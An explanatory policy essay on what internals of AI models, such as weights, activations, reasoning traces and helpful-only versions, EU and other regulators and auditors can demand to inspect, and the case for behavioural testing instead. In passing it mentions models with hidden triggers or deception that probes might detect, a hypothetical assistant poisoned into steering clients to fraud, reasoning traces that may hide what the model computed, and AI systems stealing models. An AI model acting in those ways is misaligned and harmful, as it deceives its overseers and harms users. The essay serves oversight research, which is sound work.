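# Which Internal Facts About an AI Regulators and Auditors Should Be Entitled to See

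## What there is to see inside an AI model, and who asks to see it

An outsider who wants to know whether an AI model is safe and lawful can give it questions and tasks and judge its responses, or can examine the model itself and its history: the numbers it consists of, the calculations it runs on a given question, the text it writes to itself before answering, and the records its maker kept while training and testing it. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Providers keep most of this material private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because anyone who copies the file containing the model's numbers has the model. EU law now lets a public authority demand this material. In the United States, six leading companies have voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors.

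"Opening up" a model can mean publishing a file for anyone to download, or letting one civil servant run one test on a company's computers. Anyone who proposes it therefore has to specify who would see which fact, and under what conditions.

### From a riddle to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes a riddle that makes a useful example. What is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns?

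A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the network makes a mistake on an example, and it does this over billions or trillions of examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, so the model answers the riddle with the same weights it would use for a tax question.

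When the riddle arrives, software cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Every layer then combines the numbers from the layer before with its own weights. For a single unit the sum looks like this:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights on those connections, b is a constant that the network also learned in training, and f is a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and b at zero, the unit produces 0.7, which is its activation. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the activations depend on the prompt, which here is the riddle. Researchers in interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect properties in them,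 such as whether the model is being deceptive.

The last layer scores every token that could come next, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to produce the next one.

A model without reasoning starts on its answer straight away. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adapted its examples from real responses, such a model answered a riddle with "sugar cube" and then explained away the fact that sugar is white. A reasoning model first worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. This working text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A provider can show users the raw trace, meaning the full unedited text, or a summary, or nothing. The model writes the trace token by token, just as it writes the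 answer, so the trace could leave out things that happened in the activations.

A model's internals are its weights, activations and raw reasoning traces, which last for very different lengths of time. Weights stay in storage for months or years. Activations are held in the memory of the chips doing the calculation, where the same request or the next one may overwrite them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank activations as the most perishable evidence after an AI incident and consider recovery largely out of reach unless someone had set up recording beforehand. An investigator who has the weights and the complete original input can run the model again and study fresh activations. The rerun may still differ from the original, because the outcome can depend on the model version, random token choices, and any documents or tools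 the model used.

### What the provider keeps from development

Each stage of developing a model leaves records. The provider first collects and filters training data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training feeds that data to the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, the provider saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Post-training then rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones, partly to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The provider can also keep a version without this safety training, which evaluators call a helpful-only model.

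The provider then builds the model into a product, adding standing instructions, filters and tools such as a web browser. Once people use the product, it can log requests, responses and actions, and failures lead to incident records. Training data, code, checkpoints, internal test results, logs and incident records together make up the development records.

A checkpoint is both a record and a working model, so an auditor can test it as well as read about it. This matters when a problem starts early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught one recent incident, because it arose much earlier.

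### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts its terms for auditors' access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations work this way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had mostly black-box access when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tests because it lacked harder tasks, which access to the weights would not obviously have supplied.

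Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as next-token probabilities or the reasoning trace. White-box access lets the auditor analyze the weights and activations and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also provides gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Attackers and auditors both use gradients to find inputs that make a model misbehave.

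An auditor can have white-box access to a model without holding a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" form in which the auditor can run any analysis on the provider's system but cannot copy the weights. Every testing technique in their comparison that works with full white-box access also works with this form.

Writers use these labels differently, so two audits can sound more alike than they were. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify raw reasoning traces as black-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for someone who has a product's logs and prompts but no internals. Reasoning traces fit better under grey-box access, since a provider can withhold them and still let an auditor see every answer.

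Access to development records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor could have either one without the other. For example, an auditor who can study the model's activations might not be able to learn what data it was trained on.

Most of the uses and dangers in the table below come from Charnock and colleagues.

| Internal fact | Question it can answer | Can the provider show it without giving a copy? | Harm if it leaks |
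|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Does the model have abilities or hidden triggers that ordinary prompts miss? | Yes. Analyses run on the provider's servers and only results leave. | Very serious. The holder can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. |
| Activations | What was going on inside the model as it handled this input? | Yes, in the same way, if someone recorded them or can rerun the input. | With enough of them, a rival or attacker may reconstruct parts of the model. |
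| Raw reasoning traces | By what written steps did the model reach its answer? Did it fail, or hold back? | Partly. A reader in a secure room takes no file away but remembers the contents. | Rivals can train cheaper models on the traces. Some may contain private or dangerous information. |
| Training data | What could the model have learned, and from where? | Yes. The auditor can send controlled queries to the dataset. | Rivals learn how the provider selects data, and personal data may escape. |
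| Checkpoints | When in training did a behaviour appear or disappear? | Yes, through the same interface as the finished model. | Much the same as for weights, and an early checkpoint may have fewer safeguards. |
| Versions without safety training | Is the model incapable of a dangerous task, or merely refusing? | Yes, but an evaluator can misuse the model without copying it. | Attackers gain an assistant that rarely refuses. |
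| Internal logs | What did the model do, with which instructions and tools? | Partly. Supervised reading works for an audit, but an investigation usually needs preserved copies. | Users lose privacy, and attackers learn how the safeguards work. |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong before, and what did the provider do about it? | Partly. Redaction can remove the most sensitive details. | Attackers may reuse weaknesses that the provider has not fixed. |

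Numbers are easier to keep confidential than text. An auditor can see the results of running a probe on a billion activations without taking a copy of any of them, but anyone who reads a reasoning trace learns its contents.

### Who asks

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's findings depend on who is investigating. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs and prompts, and can rule out some explanations. The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to examples that someone had tampered with. The regulator starts with reported outputs, cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs, and then learns that the provider has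 since updated the model. Nobody has measured how often real investigations go this way, but the provider holds the most durable evidence and may also have the most to lose from it.

An authority is a public body with legal power over providers, such as the European Commission acting through its AI Office. It requests information to enforce rules and can compel an answer. An auditor is an independent outside organisation, which may call itself an evaluator or assessor. It usually works under a contract with the company it examines, and the contract determines what it may see and publish. The same organisation can fill both roles at different times, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts then work under the Commission's powers and must keep what they learn confidential.

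A court asks a narrower question, usually whether a model caused a specific harm to a specific person. Both sides must be able to contest the evidence, so more people may have to see it than in an audit. In 2024, Casper and colleagues pointed to EU liability rules as one way for a person seeking damages to obtain evidence.

The public is in the weakest position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for withholding information from it. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, and may see little of what persuaded it. After its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),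 METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

### A right to see, and permission to see

Those redactions were possible because METR was there by agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) instead gives the Commission a legal right to request access when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The Commission can request access to weights, source code and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider has to grant it by a deadline the Commission sets. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations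 and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online edition of the text.

When a provider grants access voluntarily, it sets the terms and can decline to renew them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks using only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and readers can give it credit for that, but it could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication.

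The American arrangements are also of this kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments by six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the deadlines concerns which internals an auditor may examine.

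Voluntary access can nonetheless be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces, months before the Commission's regulation took effect. An authority that never exercises its right to access would learn less than METR did. The right matters when a provider would rather not cooperate, because the authority can then insist on access that an auditor without a contract could not get.

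There are three main views on how far either kind of access should extend. Supporters of behavioural oversight hold that authorities and auditors can learn what they need by testing the model and reading the provider's documents, without the risks of exposing the model's internals. Supporters of white-box inspection hold that any feasible set of tests will miss some dangerous faults, so qualified examiners must be able to analyse the weights and activations. Supporters of graded access hold that the depth of access should rise with the risk, up to embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider for weeks or months with access similar to its employees'.

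## What the law already lets authorities see

The EU's AI Act combines parts of all three views. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The European Commission can ask the provider of such a model for documents, test the model from outside, or demand access to its weights. Different rules cover products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities supervise most of these products and must try documents, data and tests before they can see any code.

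According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models start on 2 August 2026. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) gives a later deadline of August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

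### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

Under *Article 91* of the amended AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors. A scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission can ask it to send such a request.

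This power mainly reaches development records. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. Stored reasoning traces could plausibly count as "additional information" too, because a provider can copy them into a file like any other text. Activations are harder to get this way, because a provider can't send them if it never recorded them.

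Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Office may do this to check a provider's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do this to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. For a systemic risk investigation, which may follow a formal alert from the scientific panel, for example, the Office does not have to request documents first.

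*Consultation Response* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, argued that access to a model should always be a last resort. The Act comes close to this for compliance checks, but Article 92 sets no such condition on investigations of systemic risk.

For either purpose, the Commission may request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model inputs and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to examine the model. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to make this dialogue compulsory, arguing that it might show deeper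 access was unnecessary, but the Commission left it optional.

Under *Article 93* the Commission may order a provider to meet its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". On that wording, documents alone cannot justify an order to reduce a systemic risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. As Christoph explains, a provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

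The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Every request for access to a model must also mention the fines for refusing it.

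The Commission has few other ways to make a provider open its model. Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a provider's offices and copy the weights. Some EU laws provide for periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. But in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for such payments. The final regulation mentions them only in its rules on time limits. A provider that cared enough about secrecy could therefore pay a fine and keep its model closed, at the risk of further penalties and of losing the EU market.

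A provider could quickly lose access to the EU market, because the European Commission's implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. These measures require an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. CCIA Europe objected that the Act gives this power only over AI systems, the finished products, and not over the models inside them. The power stayed in the final text, so a provider could raise the same objection in court.

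Article 78 of the Act covers confidentiality. According to CCIA Europe, the article's second paragraph limits authorities to data strictly necessary for their powers and requires them to have adequate cybersecurity. The implementing regulation applies the same paragraph to independent experts.

More people may see the material if the Commission moves towards fining the provider. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider may then ask to see the file, which can include documents from other companies. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. It can also name in advance a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who can read the unredacted file but may not share its contents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

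The public has no comparable right. Uuk asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary after each evaluation, but the final regulation does not require one.

### What the Commission can ask to see inside a model

Article 92 names APIs and source code and leaves the rest to "further appropriate technical means". Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation specifies what those means can include. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the components it wants, the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without one, a provider could offer a connection too slow for the thousands of test runs an evaluation may need.

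Access to the weights makes white-box analysis possible. Article 2 does not settle whether the Commission receives a copy or runs its analyses on the provider's computers, so much will depend on the conditions in each decision. The text would allow an arrangement in which officials can analyse the weights but not remove them. BSA wanted the reference to weights deleted, partly because it thinks regulators can manage without them.

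**Source code** is the set of programs that people, or increasingly AI tools, write to train and run the model. It can show how the provider filtered its data, which outputs it rewarded in training and how its safeguards work. It contains nothing that the model learned.

**Hosting infrastructure.** Access to the computers that run the model would let an examiner check that the model under evaluation is the one customers use. BSA pointed out that many providers place their models on other companies' cloud platforms, and that anyone can run a model whose weights are public. In these cases, the provider may have no authority to let officials into the computers. BSA asked the Commission to limit this item to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text contains no such limit.

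The Commission can ask "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", but the regulation does not define "system state".

Under the regulation, the Commission's access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, called this an inconsistent standard that depends on the provider. This is a fair criticism, because one company may let hundreds of researchers study the weights while another allows only a handful. But the regulation's wording is that access is "not limited to" what employees have, so a provider cannot reduce the Commission's access by restricting its own staff.

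The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. Providers object that they need logs to detect theft.

Article 2 also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. For instance, a provider could not grant access to the weights and then block the software needed to analyse them.

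#### Activations and reasoning traces

Article 2 doesn't mention activations or reasoning traces. "System state" probably covers both, although a provider could contest this interpretation. In computing, a system's state is the information it holds at a given moment. While a language model is answering a prompt, that information includes the activations in the chips' memory and the text the model has produced so far, such as a reasoning trace.

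The word "modify" supports this interpretation. Interpretability researchers often change some activations partway through a calculation to see how the answer changes. An examiner can similarly edit a sentence in a reasoning trace and let the model continue from there.

A provider could reply that "system" means the software around the model, such as its tools, stored files and standing instructions. An examiner might well want to inspect and change those too. BSA worried that the word "modify" would let officials alter the behaviour of a live model, and asked that they be allowed only to inspect.

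In most evaluations the answer would make little practical difference, because an examiner with access to the weights can generate both activations and reasoning traces. Employee-level access at a provider with an interpretability team would normally include both as well. The wording matters more when the Commission is investigating a past incident. A request for information under Article 91 may be a legally safer way to obtain the original traces.

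#### Other things missing from the list

Uuk asked the Commission to state that its access extends to versions of a model without safety mitigations. The final text does not mention such versions. If a provider's employees can use one, the Commission can argue that it should have the same access. The provider could answer that the version is a different model from the one under evaluation. The same argument could arise over checkpoints from early in training.

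Fine-tuning is also missing. An examiner with the weights and enough computing power could fine-tune the model to remove much of its safety training, which would make the dispute over a separate version less important. The Commission would also have to specify in its decision whether access to the weights includes permission to alter them.

Training data is also absent, perhaps because it is not part of the model. The Commission would have to request it under Article 91 and show that it needs the data to assess compliance.

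### How industry's objections changed the rules

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final version on 20 July. The comments and PPC Land's quotations from the draft show what changed.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Included | Included |
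| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and access may go further |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" |
| Link to the evaluation's purpose | No explicit test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
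| Real-time data sharing | Commission chooses the method | Commission chooses, but may invite the provider to propose others |
| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Each expert declares interests |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The industry groups gained more on procedure than on the scope of access. BSA had asked the Commission to remove the references to weights and to employee-level access, and both remain. The new words "not limited to" make it explicit that access can exceed what an employee has.

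The revised phrase about system state is also slightly better for the Commission. It replaces "system state interaction with the model", which was hard to parse, with "the system state during interaction with the model". The new wording points to what the system holds while it processes an input, which is when a model has activations.

The new link to the evaluation's purpose limits access, but less tightly than the industry groups requested. BSA wanted access limited to what was "necessary and proportionate", and AI & Partners proposed almost the same words. A provider could more easily show that a request was unnecessary than that it was inappropriate. Providers still get some help from Article 2 itself, which refers to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation, and from Article 78, which has its own test of strict necessity.

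The Commission only dropped the words "and remove" from the draft's wording on logging. The phrase "to the extent necessary" was already there. A provider can now leave its logging software in place and switch it back on after the examination, but may still have no record of what the examiners did.

The extra week for answering preliminary findings fell short of CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. BSA also asked for oral hearings and an independent hearing officer, as in competition cases. The final regulation allows only written observations of up to 50 pages, plus annexes.

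The rules on experts changed in response to both industry and its critics. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert with ties to a competitor. Providers can now submit observations, but the Commission may dismiss an expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. Uuk worried more about experts who were too close to the providers. The Commission adopted the declaration of interests he wanted, but not his proposal to bar experts from working for a provider for 12 months after an appointment.

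### High-risk products

For high-risk products, Article 74 of the Act gives national market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, full access to the documentation and to the data sets that the provider used for training, validation and testing. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authorities need for their tasks.

An authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

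Some high-risk products also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation officially approved to assess products before they go on sale. *Annex VII* gives the notified body access to the data sets and lets it demand more tests or run its own. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the "training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, including its weights. The Act therefore provided for access to weights before the Commission wrote its 2026 regulation.

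Neither provision mentions activations or reasoning traces. A notified body with the trained model could generate both, but a market surveillance authority with only the source code could not, because the code does not contain the weights.

The two sets of rules grant access in nearly opposite orders. Authorities can see a high-risk product's training data early, but the model itself only last. When the Commission investigates a general-purpose model for systemic risk, it can ask for the weights at once, while Article 2 does not mention training data. The difference makes some sense. A hiring tool may discriminate because of flaws in a data set that an official can examine, whereas the data behind a general-purpose model is too large to read and may reveal little about what the model can do.

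Many high-risk products run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the product's maker may know little about that model. Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant, but the national authority does not get access to the model itself.

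#### The AI Office's new inspection powers

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added further powers. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most products that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, whether or not they are high-risk. These usually include chatbots from the company that trained the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines.

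ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* sets out what the Office can do with these products. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data and records, and question staff. They can call on national authorities for assistance, including the police, if a company obstructs them. They can also order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and retain data and documents that they need.

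The power to order retention could be especially useful after an incident, when logs and recorded activations may soon be lost. Articles 91 and 92 contain no similar power for models.

These powers apply to AI systems rather than to models on their own. A system contains a model, so the Office might use an inspection of a chatbot to get access to the weights inside it, but the new article does not mention weights. The Office's power to enter premises would also have limited use against a company whose servers and researchers are all in the United States.

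#### The new dates

The law amending the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the obligations for high-risk products were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

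Because of the delay, national authorities can probably make little use of their power to see source code for now. They can ask for code only to check the requirements for high-risk systems, which providers do not have to meet yet. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models kept their original start date. By the end of 2026, EU law gave the Commission a working right to examine the weights of the most capable models, while national authorities were still waiting to use their narrower right to see the code of high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

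### The Code of Practice and the first requests

Providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet the Act's obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May 2026. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

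Measure 3.5 of the Code covers access for independent outside evaluators once a model is on the market. BSA emphasises that signatories do not have to give these evaluators the weights. Signatories can offer access through an API, on their own premises or on secure hardware. BSA wanted the Commission to accept the same limits on its own access.

The measure does, however, name the model's chains of thought, where available, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, neither of which is on the Commission's list in Article 2. An evaluator working under the voluntary Code therefore has a clear basis for asking to read the chains of thought, while the Commission has to rely on a general phrase in the binding regulation. But the Commission can demand the weights and fine a provider that refuses.

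The Commission first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

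According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevent people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

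Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how binding they are. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and obliges the provider to answer. According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to reply but face a fine for not replying only after a second request.

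In its August requests, the Commission asked for documents and explanations. It asked how much access outside evaluators get to a model, which is a much smaller step than demanding access for itself. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has since demanded access under Article 92, and neither that article nor the implementing regulation requires it to announce such a demand.

Limited staffing may be one reason to begin with paperwork. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and that there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation of models.

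### Outside the EU

The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI rely on documents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives officials a right to examine weights or activations.

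Mandatory audits may come next. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want them. The federal White House accord remains voluntary and sets no deadline concerning AI internals.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models by agreement with the companies that make them. An agreement can cover internals if the company consents. So although the institute is a government body, its position is closer to METR's than to the Commission's.

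China requires providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also require a provider under inspection to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give the authorities necessary technical and data support. The duty to provide support is broad enough that officials might use it to demand access to a model, but the rules do not mention weights, activations or reasoning traces.

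## The case for testing behaviour and reading documents only

California and New York rely on documents from providers. Supporters of behavioural oversight think the law should require little more than this, as long as someone also tests the model. Some of them would allow deeper access as a last resort.

### Judging a model by what it does

A model harms people through its outputs and actions, whatever calculations produce them. *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, a 2023 statement from the free-market think tank R Street, therefore argues that rules should cover "system outcomes instead of system inputs or design". It warns that officials who insist on understanding every part of a system will inspect it endlessly and delay useful products because of guesses about harm. One example it gives of its preferred approach is the American road safety agency's use of its recall powers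 in 2023 to make Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles.

a16z's *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development* makes a similar argument using a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with one, but does not dictate how hammers are made. (a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain from lighter rules.) Its other example, murder, seems at first to count against it, because a murder conviction depends on intent and a behavioural test cannot directly show what a model was aiming at. But courts establish intent without brain scans. They infer it from what the defendant did, said and wrote, and an authority with test results and documents would have similar evidence.

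R Street would mostly wait for evidence of actual harm. That approach poorly suits the large-scale risks in the AI Act, where the first accident could be a catastrophe. The view is stronger if the authority tests models before anyone gets hurt.

Tests are also practical, because an authority can repeat them and give the same test to every provider's model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They had 15 models from four companies write the next reply, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained misbehaviour. When they changed the judge to another OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models swapped order. Comparing internals is harder, because each network arranges its activations differently, so a probe trained on one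 company's model will not generally work on another's.

A judge can also read a request for a nerve agent recipe, and the model's reply, without knowing anything about neural networks.

Even critics of this view accept part of it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias and robustness, and for showing that a capability is present. If a model writes working malware during a test, auditors don't need to see its activations to establish that it has that capability.

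### Interpretability could mislead an authority

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists findings that looked convincing but failed later tests. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. When researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, the maps barely changed, so they could hardly have been showing what the model had learned. Others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried different texts. An official who saw only the first result in either case might have based a decision on it.

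The AI Act already allows this mistake, because it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output but sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a provider could technically satisfy the rule with saliency maps.

Some of the strongest supporters of interpretability have opposed making it compulsory. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability.

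However, these sources don't quite support denying authorities access to model internals. AI Frontiers objects to explaining models neuron by neuron and recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, which still requires access to activations. Amodei argued against forcing companies to use an immature technique, and a right of access does not force them to use any. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that either internal or behavioural methods will become highly reliable, but thinks internal methods add a useful signal because they can fail in different ways from behavioural ones.

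Interpretability methods are immature, which is a good reason for an authority to give their findings little weight. It justifies refusing access only if access is itself costly or dangerous, as the industry groups argue it is.

### Documents first, weights last

The comments that BSA and CCIA Europe sent on the Commission's draft regulation differ in detail, but together they suggest this order:

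1. The Commission asks for documents under Article 91.
2. It holds a structured dialogue with the provider.
3. If questions remain, it tests the model through an API, which CCIA Europe calls "the preferred method".
4. It considers deeper access only when all of this has failed. BSA would rule out the weights even then, and suggests joint testing or a secure computing environment that leaves the model in the provider's custody.

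Both groups rely on the rule in Article 92 that every request for access must state its purpose and reasons. BSA objected that nothing required employee-level access to be necessary for that purpose. If the Commission wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, it can ask the model, and would struggle to explain why it also needed the source code. BSA also wants the provider and the Commission to agree on how to log the examination, so that the provider can check that officials kept to their stated purpose. CCIA Europe adds that switching off the logs could conflict with the provider's duty under the Act to keep its model secure.

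Apart from theft and trade secrets, the groups worry most about precedent. BSA argues that if the EU can compel a company to open its model, governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law may demand the same.

Proportionality is a sensible principle, but it does not always favour behavioural tests. If the Commission is looking for a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts miss, a necessity test could justify examining the weights. The argument therefore depends on whether less intrusive methods can answer the Commission's question. BSA says they can fully achieve the AI Office's objectives, but offers no evidence. The secure computing environment it suggests could even allow an examiner to analyse the weights without taking a copy.

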